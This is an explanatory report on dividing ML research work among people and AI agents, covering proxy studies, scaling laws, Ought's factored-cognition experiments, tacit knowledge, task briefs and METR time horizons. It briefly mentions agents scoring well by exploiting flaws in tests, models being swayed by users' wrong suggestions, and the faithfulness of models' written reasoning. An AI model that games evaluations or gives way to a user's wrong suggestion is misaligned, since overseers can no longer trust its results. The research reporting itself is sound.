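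If a team knows which parts interact, it can put them in the same piece of work. In a variation on their method for late changes to a domain, Chen and colleagues recomputed the changed domains and some unchanged ones that could affect the same tests. This raised the share of the benefit they kept from 95% to 98% and still took 67% fewer proxy runs than a full recomputation.

### Fixed tests

Teams weaken the remaining links between parts in several ways. The simplest is a fixed evaluation suite, which lets people working separately produce comparable results. Chen and colleagues score every mixture on the same 52 tasks, using the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. This probability can vary even among models too small to answer a hard question correctly, so the measure works for small proxies as well as larger models.

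A suite fails as an interface when its score no longer measures what people think it does. During Sengupta's project, a faulty piece of GPU code let the model use information from the next token, which it was supposed to predict. The resulting loss was very low but invalid. The fault appeared only at particular widths, so tests on narrower models had missed it. A worker who received only the loss would have had good reason to adopt whatever change seemed to have produced it.

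A test suite also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If everyone chooses their settings by the same tests, they will gradually select changes that happen to suit those tests. Sengupta used one held-out body of text for both tuning and the final comparison, and so describes the figures as development results. A leader can guard against this by reserving some tests for the final check. Damage to a capability that no test covers is harder to guard against, because separate workers can cause it without anyone noticing.

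### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as it gets more parameters, data or compute. A common form is L = E + aC⁻ᵇ, where L is the error, C is compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are fitted to small runs. A team running small experiments can use a scaling law to give the planners of a large run a curve, rather than only reporting which method did best. The planners need the curve and its uncertainty, but not the details of every experiment.

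The curve matters because the method that is better at small scale may be worse at large scale. Suppose one method's removable error is 1.5C⁻⁰·⁰⁵ and another's is 1.6C⁻⁰·⁰⁶, with C measured in multiples of a small run. The second method starts about 7% worse, catches up at roughly 635 times the compute, and then stays ahead. A proxy study at a single small size would favor the first method. But the exponents differ by only 0.01, so a small mistake in fitting them would move the crossing point a long way.

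In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data, but it gave too little weight to data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues explain that later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule to small model sizes, uncounted parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The two rules lead to similar efficiency within the range that Kaplan's team tested, but diverge at larger scales.

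A scaling law can also contain a hidden decomposition. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* criticises methods that fit the effect of a data mixture on small models and handle growth in model size as a separate step. If the best mixture changes with size, the two steps aren't independent. Fitting the effects of mixture and size together avoids the problem but generally takes more runs.

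### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. Searching for the best values on a very large model takes too much compute, so developers search on a small one and calculate the large model's values from the result. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the best-known method, the maximal update parametrisation, or μP, which adjusts a model's starting weights and learning rates so that training behaves consistently as the layers get wider.

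In the version that *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tested, a model m times as wide as the proxy uses a learning rate of η/m for its main internal matrices, where η is the best rate for the proxy. The spread of those matrices' starting values shrinks by a factor of √m. For example, if a proxy of width 128 trains best at 0.008, a model of width 1,024 would use 0.001 for those matrices. The small-model team can then hand over just the proxy's best learning rate and the scaling rule.

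The rule can be simpler than μP. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) found that a single alteration to the standard parametrisation made learning rates carry over about as well. But a change in something other than width can break the transfer:

- **Depth.** *Weight Scale Rebalancing* found that μP worked across widths on image models but not for a much deeper model, which learned its training data poorly.
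- **Length of training.** *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) found that longer runs need lower peak learning rates. A team can correct for this with a further formula, which it also has to fit.
- **Weight decay.** Research that *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reviews suggests that the transfer mainly holds early in training, unless developers also adjust the weight decay.
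- **Data.** The inventors of μP tuned their proxies on the same data as the large model, and warned that the settings might not carry over to other datasets.

The data-mixture project is meant to change the data, so a learning rate that the training team tuned on the current mixture may handicap the new one. The brief for the proxy study therefore has to specify whose learning rate to use and what data it was tuned on.

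### Is machine-learning research modular enough?

There is a good case that an ML project can be cut into separate parts. Sengupta's large gains mostly combined, and a purely additive model ranked data mixtures well. Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements to transformers (the standard design for language models) since 2017 gave about the same proportional saving at every size they tested. On this view, a leader can give each idea to a different person, test it with little compute and combine the winners, as long as somebody checks the combination.

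The opposing view is that the links that matter most appear only at full scale. Sculley and colleagues warn that small-scale results rarely reflect what happens in the full system. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8 times to 29 times as they demanded lower error. They attribute 88% of the total gain up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers and the move to Chinchilla scaling combined. A lab that ranked ideas by their savings on tiny models would therefore have underrated the transformer, the most valuable idea of the period.

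Gundlach and colleagues detected that the transformer's advantage grows with scale by training models of several sizes, all under 30 million parameters, and comparing the slopes. Small runs can't reveal other effects of scale, like whatever made the training error diverge in Meta's OPT run. The public evidence doesn't show how common such effects are, because nearly all the controlled studies of interactions use models far below frontier size.

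On balance, the evidence favours dividing the search for large improvements but keeping the final choice among small ones together. Dividing too much can also do more harm than dividing too little. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* simulated groups improving a system whose parts depend on one another. Too little division slowed improvement and could leave the system stuck with an inferior design, while too much could stop improvement altogether, with the groups cycling. A data team and a training team could get caught in the same kind of cycle, each readjusting to the other's last change. When a planner can't tell whether two tasks are coupled, it is safer to give both to one person. If the data-mixture team runs short of time, it should cut the number of mixtures in the proxy study before it cuts the larger check run, because only the check run tests the new data at a size the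 team hasn't already fitted.

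## What did experiments in solving problems piece by piece find?

Groups that worked on a problem in small pieces usually needed more time than one person working alone, and often didn't finish. Much of the direct evidence comes from Ought, a non-profit research organisation that in 2018 began testing how far people can divide up hard thinking. The rest comes from crowdsourcing projects and early language models.

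### The factored-cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition means solving a hard problem through many small tasks, each done by someone who sees only part of it. The hypothesis is that this can work for almost any intellectual problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, you can answer many questions, but probably not one about a field of physics you have never heard of. If you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, each with 15 minutes and able to delegate to 100 more, up to 10,101 people, including you, could do about 2,500 hours of work, with nobody working for more than 15 minutes. The thought experiment is about which questions would still be out of reach.

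Ought cared about the answer because of AI safety. A person may be unable to check a long piece of reasoning by a very capable AI system, but might be able to check each step if the steps are small enough. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed a training method based on this idea, iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification stage, a person or model answers a question by dividing it among copies of the model. In the distillation stage, developers train a new model to give the same answers directly. The next round of amplification uses this new model. The system could become more capable each round while the steps people supervise stay small. But if important problems don't divide this way, developers would be tempted to use more capable systems that are harder to supervise.

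In principle, anything a computer can calculate can be done in small steps. Ought demonstrated this with a program that records how a person answers simple questions and reuses the answers. It tested the program on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After a person had worked through two short expressions, the program could evaluate all others by itself. It is harder to tell whether people who each see very little can find a good way to divide a problem that nobody has yet solved.

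### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

From September to November 2018, Ought ran an experiment called Relay. Each player spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle and then handed it to someone new, along with a shared document of notes and the code so far. An example of this type of puzzle is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a typical problem.

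By Ought's count at the time, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, solving four in about 47 hours of total work. The experimenters concluded that the relay approach could solve some problems but was less efficient than one person working alone. But they hadn't run a controlled comparison, and the low success rate partly reflects how few attempts each problem received. The average was seven attempts, or 70 minutes, which is within the range that one person would have needed, so many of the chains may have stopped too early.

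Even so, players spent much of their time catching up. The notes on some problems grew to ten pages, and a player could spend a whole turn reading them. The longest chain had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in total and never found a one-line mistake in the code. To find it, a player would have had to understand both the problem and the program, which was difficult in ten minutes.

Players made more progress when someone had left them a clear next step. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. This made it a good task to delegate.

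Nobody in Relay had the job of planning, so each player had to understand the situation, choose a next step, carry it out and prepare the handover. Ought found that groups did better when players gave up some of their own progress to make the next person's turn easier, but players usually needed several attempts to learn this. Useful habits included restating the problem in simpler terms, writing tests for its parts and marking which tasks were ready to start. Some players might not have been able to solve the puzzles alone, so the division of work may not explain every failure.

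In another series of experiments, Ought divided the work more strictly, using an app called Mosaic. A participant could answer a question or break it into subquestions for other people, who saw only their own part. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. A question that would take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few.

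Ought believed the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. Most sessions allowed about 90 seconds per turn, which made people frantic. The organisers came to prefer limiting how many characters each person could read and write, since this also keeps tasks small but gives people time to think.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Checking someone else's work might be easier to divide than producing it. Ought (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then built the best case for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that might undermine it. Judges who hadn't read the review each rated single steps, such as whether some quotations supported a subclaim. An argument passed only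 if every step passed.

The main analysis covered 49 arguments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When judges rated the steps of the full arguments, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. A simpler version, in which quotations supported the claim directly, reached 65%. The difference is too small to show that the extra level of division helped.

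These results also depend on a pass mark that the researchers chose after seeing the data. Under one alternative, accuracy on the full arguments fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The judges often disagreed about the same step, so a small change in how the researchers combined the judges' ratings could change the verdict.

The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists. It looked plausible because the supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The full review showed that they were older, partly by mentioning that one had graduated from college, but this evidence was hard to fit into a short quotation. The probability that the claim was true was above 0.6 given only the quotations and below 0.1 given the whole review as well, so even a careful judge who saw only the quotations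 would have been misled.

Nine false claims passed under one setting, eight of them partly because judges overlooked missing evidence. Eight of the nine also included steps that were still too complicated. Twelve true claims were rejected under the same setting, eight of them partly because of mistakes by the experts who built the arguments. These experts were Ought employees who had read the whole review and knew the purpose of the experiment, so even well-informed planners found it hard to divide an argument into steps that strangers could judge.

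The leader of an ML project can end up in the same position as the judges. A worker may report that a new data mixture beat the old one by two points, and the result may look convincing until the leader learns that several runs with the old mixture crashed early.

### When the plan has to change

Crowdsourcing companies and researchers have divided work among paid strangers for years, often with tasks much longer than ten minutes. They commonly use a workflow, a sequence of tasks specified in advance, which works well for jobs such as transcribing speech or labelling pictures of galaxies. *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues) extended the approach to engineering and design, with software managing the handoffs between experts.

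Some of the same researchers later tried flash teams on more open-ended projects. *Flash Organizations* (Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, 2017) reports that the pilot teams kept failing because nobody could fully divide the goals in advance. The researchers then built a system with a leader at the top of a hierarchy of teams. Anyone could propose changes to the tasks, roles or teams, and someone higher up reviewed each proposal.

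Three leaders from outside the research group used it to build an app for ambulance crews, a storytelling card game and a web portal for planning workshops. Each had six weeks, and together they hired 93 workers. All three projects met their goals, and outside experts judged the quality of the results acceptable. The workers completed 639 tasks, with a median length of about three hours. The organisations made 566 changes to their plans, or almost nine for every ten tasks.

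Some changes were minor, such as giving a task more time, but others came from discoveries that a fixed workflow couldn't have anticipated. Users who tried a prototype of the ambulance app found that it didn't suit severe injuries, and the redesign added 15 tasks. The makers of the card game hired 12 poets to write verses separately, then realised that the verses needed a consistent tone and hired another poet to revise them. Each verse was a reasonable task to delegate, but none of the 12 poets could make the whole set consistent by working only on their own verses.

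Team leads, who managed part of a project and could see how the parts fitted together, proposed about two-thirds of the changes. Ordinary workers proposed 31% of the changes to the card game but none to the ambulance app, so good revisions didn't always have to come from the people doing the tasks.

The study shows that adaptable organisations can succeed at this kind of work, but not how much their adaptability contributed. It had no comparison group, and Valentine and colleagues give few details about the failed pilots. Some workers also complained that the freedom to change the plan had replaced careful planning. They would have preferred more preparation and fewer changes.

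### Early tests with language models

Language models let researchers repeat these experiments without recruiting people. EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, on arithmetic with nested brackets. In the stepwise version, the model simplified an expression a little at a time, such as by rewriting (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1 as (18 + 7) × 1 − 1, then as 25 × 1 − 1, and finally as 24. In the direct version, it had to give the answer immediately.

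| Levels of nesting | Correct when working in steps | Correct when answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% |

The stepwise version also gave the model more computation, because its response was longer. To check whether this explained the gain, EleutherAI padded the direct version with blank spaces to the same length. The padding didn't help, so the intermediate results seem to have mattered.

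Accuracy still fell quickly as the problems grew, since one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never corrects a mistake, it will get a 20-step calculation right only about 36% of the time. On a set of word problems, GPT-3 scored about 22% when it worked in steps, compared with 20% for guessing. Those problems required the model to work out which calculation to do, and the worked examples often didn't show how to do that.

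Modern models are far better at arithmetic, but a study from 2023 addresses a question that doesn't depend on the model's strength: how much does it matter whether the worker on one part can see the rest? Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), tested an Anthropic model on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They compared three methods:

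- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step before answering.
- **Decomposition in one context.** The model writes subquestions and answers them, with the original question and all its earlier work in view.
- **Factored decomposition.** The model writes subquestions, and separate copies answer them without seeing the original question. The model then combines their answers.

The researchers also measured faithfulness, which is how well the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning and checked whether the final answer changed. If it rarely changed, the model was probably not relying on what it had written. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer.

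| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Dividing the question barely reduced accuracy as long as the model could see everything. Hiding the rest of the problem reduced accuracy by about four points, perhaps partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that were unanswerable without more context. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the transcripts and found that when a copy of the model failed to answer a subquestion, the model might ask it again without fixing it.

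Hiding context also had a benefit. The copies that answered the subquestions were less likely to be swayed by the user's wrong suggestion, because they usually hadn't seen it. For the same reason, the leader of the data-mixture project might decide not to tell the person scoring the models which mixture the team hopes will win. The scorer needs to know how to run the tests, but knowing the team's preference could only bias the result.

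### The split, the missing context or the time?

A group can fail because somebody divided the problem badly, because workers lacked information they needed, or because they ran out of time. These causes have different remedies, but most of the experiments changed several things at once, so the last column below is a judgment about the most likely cause.

| Experiment | Who divided the problem | What each worker could see | Most likely source of trouble |
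|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | The players, as they worked | The whole problem, with earlier notes and code | Too little time to catch up |
| Mosaic | The participants | One question and the answers to its subquestions | Too little time overall |
| Film reviews | Experts who had read the review | One step of the argument | Missing context, and steps that were still too hard |
| Pilots with flash teams | Project planners, in advance | Their place in a fixed workflow | A split that nobody could revise |
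| GPT-3 arithmetic | The researchers, through worked examples | The whole calculation | Steps that were too hard for the model |
| Factored decomposition | The model | One subquestion | Missing context |

None of these is a clear example of a bad initial split, although a later experiment may be. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divide questions into subtasks and answer the subtasks it was confident about. People answered the rest, and the model combined the results. The people could see all the subtasks and the model's proposed answers, so they had much more context than Ought's judges.

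The method raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on factual questions that required a search, compared with people working unaided. It made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had divided these cases by conversation topic, although the task was to decide whether someone was being deceptive. People could answer every subtask correctly and still learn little about the original question. The experiment had only 191 questions across eight datasets, so the size of each gain is uncertain.

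A leader could easily make a similar mistake in ML research. Suppose a model has become worse at following instructions, and the leader asks one person to examine the data, another the training code and a third the tests. If the fault lies in how the data and the code interact, each might report that their part looks fine, and giving them more time wouldn't help much. The leader would have to divide the problem by possible explanation, so that each person could follow one explanation across all three parts.

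### Would a much larger group do better?

Supporters of factored cognition can reply that small trials with volunteers are weak evidence about a proposal meant for enormous trees of tasks. Ought called its early experiments exploratory and didn't expect them to provide substantial evidence either way. Stuhlmüller, its chief executive, acknowledged that they were small and that larger ones would be necessary.

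Training could approximate far larger groups than the human experiments used. If every worker can ask two subquestions and each round of training adds one level to the tree, 100 rounds would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly a million trillion trillion. Nobody would run such a tree, because the trained model would learn to predict its answers. Overhead that makes a small human group far too slow might then be acceptable. Copies of a model could also practise one method of working together and all use it, whereas new Relay players had to learn from scratch.

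This is a fair reason not to treat Relay as a refutation, but it isn't evidence that the larger system would work. Training would have to reproduce the tree's answers accurately through many rounds, and a persuasive mistake near the bottom could spread upwards. Human organisations also tend to have more trouble coordinating as they grow. And unless some workers can go back to the full text, adding more of them can't recover information that the split has hidden from them all, as happened with the quotations about the activists.

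The reply is also of little use to someone running an ML project with 20 people or a few hundred agents, who can't rely on an astronomical number of workers to make up for the overhead. However, workers on such a project can know its purpose, spend days on a task, ask questions and read the original data, which are advantages that Ought deliberately removed from its experiments. Ought's results are therefore a poor guide to how slow a real team would be, but a good reason to keep those advantages when dividing the work.

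## What is lost when a research task is written down?

Ought's experimenters withheld context from their workers. On a real project nobody means to withhold anything, but a brief still leaves out much of what an experienced researcher would use to do the task. Part of what it leaves out is tacit knowledge, know-how that a person uses but hasn't put into words, and perhaps couldn't. The idea comes from the physical chemist Michael Polanyi, who held that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

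### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in 1970. It was fairly cheap, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. One group built what looked like an exact copy, couldn't make it work and gave up.

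Secrecy was part of the reason, since some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. But the builders themselves often didn't know which details mattered. One Canadian scientist realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant, and he realised this only because of his earlier experience.

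Instructions could also be too exact. For one version of the laser, the source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed precise machining, which one laboratory found impossible. Another laboratory succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one succeeded with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation between the laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

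### Why knowledge goes unwritten

Collins later sorted tacit knowledge into five categories in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000), using another measurement that was hard to reproduce. A team in Moscow had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals. For about 20 years, nobody in the West could get above roughly an eighth of the Russian value. A group in Glasgow came much closer in 1999, after exchanging visits with the Moscow team. For someone writing a brief, the five categories reduce to three reasons why knowledge is missing.

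Sometimes useful knowledge is lost because nobody bothered to write it down. The Glasgow group pumped air out of its chamber for two and a half hours before each run. Its Russian visitor took half as long, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. Published reports rarely mention such details. The equivalent in machine learning is remembering that a colleague tried an idea last year and it failed. One sentence about this in the brief could save a new worker a week, if somebody thinks to include it.

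Sometimes the expert doesn't realise that the reader lacks the knowledge. A difficult experiment has countless variables, so the expert may not think to mention one and the newcomer may not know to ask about it. Suppose a team's internal score for chat quality goes up whenever answers get longer, and everyone on the team discounts it out of habit. The leader includes the score in a list of tests without mentioning this, and an outside worker reports an impressive gain. Rereading the brief won't reveal the omission, because the brief looks complete to the person who wrote it. In Collins's cases, people discovered these gaps by watching each other work. A quicker substitute is to have the worker explain their plan before starting.

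Some knowledge is very hard to put into words. The Glasgow experimenters hung each crystal from a greased thread. The crystal wobbled if there was too much grease, and the thread stuck and slipped if there was too little. One of them judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, but could not specify it. It can be similarly hard to explain how to recognise an unhealthy loss curve, the plot of a model's error during training. An experienced researcher may suspect trouble before the error starts to climb, perhaps because the curve recovers too slowly from each small spike. A rule such as "stop if the loss rises by 5%" would miss some bad runs and end some good ones. But a loss curve is easier to share than a greased thread, because the worker can see exactly what the expert sees. A leader can attach plots of earlier runs and note how each one turned out.

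### How much slower is someone without context?

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, measured the effect of missing context on a small scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) compares how long maintainers of a METR code repository and outside contractors took to resolve real issues (written requests for a fix or change) from that repository. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A maintainer then scored each solution, with 1 meaning ready to use.

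| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Contractor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 16.2 | 1 |
| Reweight the runs in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| One half of an issue that the researchers had split | 5 min | 69 min, on a slightly different version | 13.8 | 1 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 0.75 |

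The ratio is informative about context because METR's contractors were skilled professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that the task description omits and most outside experts don't know. A maintainer remembers past bugs, knows where to look in the code, and knows whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. The reweighting issue consisted of a short title and one sentence saying that the procedure didn't reweight runs. That was enough for a maintainer, but the contractor's solution still needed changes after almost two hours of work.

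Four pairs are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. Some contractors also had to look up tools and statistical methods, so the ratio reflects gaps in general knowledge as well as missing context. It also shouldn't be applied to long tasks. If a newcomer needs an extra hour to get oriented, a five-minute job takes 13 times as long, but a 40-hour study takes only 2.5% longer. A long study probably requires more orientation than a small fix, but nobody has shown that orientation time grows in proportion to the length of the task.

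Context also helped people check the work. Maintainers took an average of three and a half minutes to mark a solution and mostly agreed with one another, while contractors took eight minutes and agreed much less. A leader who delegates both a task and its review may therefore lose context at both steps.

Kwa and colleagues gave the same issues to three models from 2024. The contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, but the maintainers' times didn't. In about 30 attempts, no model added the comments, which took a maintainer five minutes. The models knew the tools, unlike the contractors, but struggled with the wider context of the code. This affects how to read METR's main measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. An eight-hour time horizon describes work that would take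 a capable newcomer eight hours but might take an insider far less.

### Rebuilding research from its paper

A published paper is like a brief written for strangers, so attempts to reproduce papers give some idea of how much they leave out. In 2019, Raff reported trying to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 (64%), according to *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026).

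AI agents started from a much lower level. PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, has agents replicate 20 papers from scratch and grades their work against detailed lists of requirements. The best agent in the original tests scored 21% on average.

Agents have since become very good at rerunning code that authors release. Princeton University's *CORE-Bench Hard* tests this, and its makers have declared it solved. Reproducing a result with less to work from is still difficult. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and selected one result from each for agents to reproduce. The table shows how the best of four models did on each group of papers.

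| What the papers' authors released | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| No code, though the data was public | 15% |

None of the four was among the strongest models of the time. *PaperBenchX* (2026) tested some of the strongest, but mostly on tasks from other sciences, such as photonics and chemistry. The highest average mark was 59%, but the best agent fully reproduced 14% of the 93 tasks. Agents often built and ran most of an experiment but failed to show that the result supported the paper's claim.

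These figures don't isolate the effect of missing information, because an agent without code also has more work to do. Agents in the Salunkhe study failed on most papers even when they had everything. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Papers do omit information, though. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the computing time needed for an experiment directly from the paper in only 20 of 100 cases.

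Filling such gaps seems to be partly a separate skill from writing code. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed figures from papers and gave agents an hour to recreate the experiment behind each one, at a smaller scale if necessary. They trained a fairly small model to direct a much larger coding agent. On types of papers the small model hadn't trained on, the pair scored 8% higher on average than the coding agent alone, so the small model contributed something the larger one lacked.

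### Two briefs for the proxy study

In the data-mixture project, a hurried leader might write this brief for the study with small models:

> Train small models on the current data mixture and the new candidates, using our usual settings. Run the evaluations and tell us which mixture is best by Friday.

A member of the data team could do a good job with these instructions, but an outsider would have to guess which settings are usual, how small the models should be, and what the team will do with the answer. The better brief below is also invented. The rows marked "added" contain kinds of information that the first brief omits.

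| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose (added) | In week four we decide whether to train our next large model on a new mixture. We need to predict the gap at full size, so the trend across sizes matters more than the winner at any one size. |
| Task | Train the current mixture and three candidates at three model sizes, with two random seeds each (24 runs). Use the frozen data and the attached list of tests. Use the low learning rate that the training team approved for proxies, because it tuned the production rate on the current mixture. Fit the trend yourself and report every run, including failures. |
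| Known failures (added) | Last year a code-heavy mixture won at 100 million parameters and lost at one billion. The chat score rises with the length of the answer, so don't rely on it alone. Our last study of this size took 31 runs to produce 24 usable ones. |
| What would surprise us (added) | Identical runs usually differ by about 0.3 points. A gain of more than 3 points probably means that test questions have leaked into the training data. If the best mixture changes with model size, tell us the same day. |
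| When to stop and ask (added) | Ask before continuing if a domain runs out of text, or if one mixture crashes more often than the others. If time runs short, drop a candidate and keep all three sizes. |

Knowing the purpose helps the worker deal with problems the leader didn't foresee. If every run at one size fails, a worker who knows the team needs a trend will try another size rather than report only the remaining two sizes. The brief also omits which mixture the team hopes will win.

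The line about 31 runs follows a suggestion from Collins, who wanted scientists to report how hard a result was to obtain. In his made-up example, a first success takes 17 months and about 165 runs, and later measurements take about seven. Without a figure like this, a worker whose first few runs crash can't tell whether the crashes are ordinary difficulty or a sign that something is wrong.

When a brief mentions an idea that failed, it should give the conditions, because an idea that failed with last year's data may work now. It should fix only the choices that affect whether the results are comparable, such as the data, tests and learning rate, and not the order of the runs. Very specific instructions can hold back a capable agent, as Anthropic found with its automated researchers. The laboratory that struggled to machine its electrodes had a similar problem.

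### Could agents find the context themselves?

A leader might reasonably ask whether an agent needs such a brief, since writing one takes time. An agent with access to the team's code, chat logs and past experiments could look up last year's failed mixture and study every saved loss curve alongside its outcome. That is far more than the Glasgow group could learn from a week's visit.

Some research supports this view. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, built an agent that fills gaps in a paper using code from related papers, the results of running its own code, and practices common to similar projects. On 40 recent papers, its implementations performed within about 10% of the official ones on average. *The Relic Condition* (2026) makes the related argument that academics' publications expose much of the unwritten knowledge they use to review, supervise and advise.

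However, Li and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent can't settle from the paper alone but can settle with those sources. This definition excludes anything that remains unrecoverable, so their results can't show how much of that there is.

Even complete records would lack some context. A log may show that a run ended on Tuesday but not whether it ended because the idea had failed or because somebody else needed the chips. People also abandon ideas in conversation before anyone tests them. An agent has to suspect a problem before it can search for it. Kwa and colleagues found that agents whose instructions mentioned the documentation for an unfamiliar interface often guessed how the interface worked and read the documentation only after an error. Newer agents may be better at this, but a worker who has no reason to doubt the chat score still won't search the logs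 for complaints about it.

Frontier work also keeps producing knowledge that nobody has yet put into words. Collins expected this of any developing science, because people run new experiments before they fully understand them. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 pointed out that many details of organising large training runs were missing from models' training data, though it was unclear how much this would matter. A company's private logs would supply some of these details.

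Reproducing a result is easier than doing new research partly because the agent knows that somebody has already obtained it. A physicist told Collins about a laser that took great patience to start: "Once you know it will go you can do it." The Glasgow group kept trying after months of failure because its members had come to trust the Russian scientists. An archive can't give an agent that assurance about an experiment nobody has done.

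Agents also need to know when a result is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which agents tried to produce papers worthy of a leading conference on questions that human researchers had already studied. The agents handled the engineering but couldn't judge when they had adequately solved the problem. They could use the web but not a laboratory's private records, which might have helped.

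As agents get better at searching a team's records, leaders can write less about background such as past failures. They will still have to state the task's purpose, how large an improvement must be to be adopted, and when the agent should stop and ask, because these depend on choices about the current project that the records may not contain.

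## How large should a delegated task be?

Long tasks fail more often than short ones, but splitting work into more tasks means writing more briefs and checking more results. To decide how much work to put in each brief, a leader has to know how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For AI agents, most of the evidence comes from METR's time horizons.

### How METR measures time horizons

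METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures how long each task takes a person and how often an agent completes it. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. An agent attempts every task six times, about 1,000 runs in total, and reviewers look for runs in which it scored well by exploiting a flaw in the test.

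METR then fits a curve to the results. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) writes the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours as 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is in human hours, and agents usually finish several times faster.

In early 2025, the best model had a time horizon of 59 minutes. By May 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the longest horizon would pass 40 hours about two months later. Models did less well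 on METR's tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. METR treats the average human time for each task as exact and leaves out failed human attempts. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without these simplifications. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

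### A constant risk of failure

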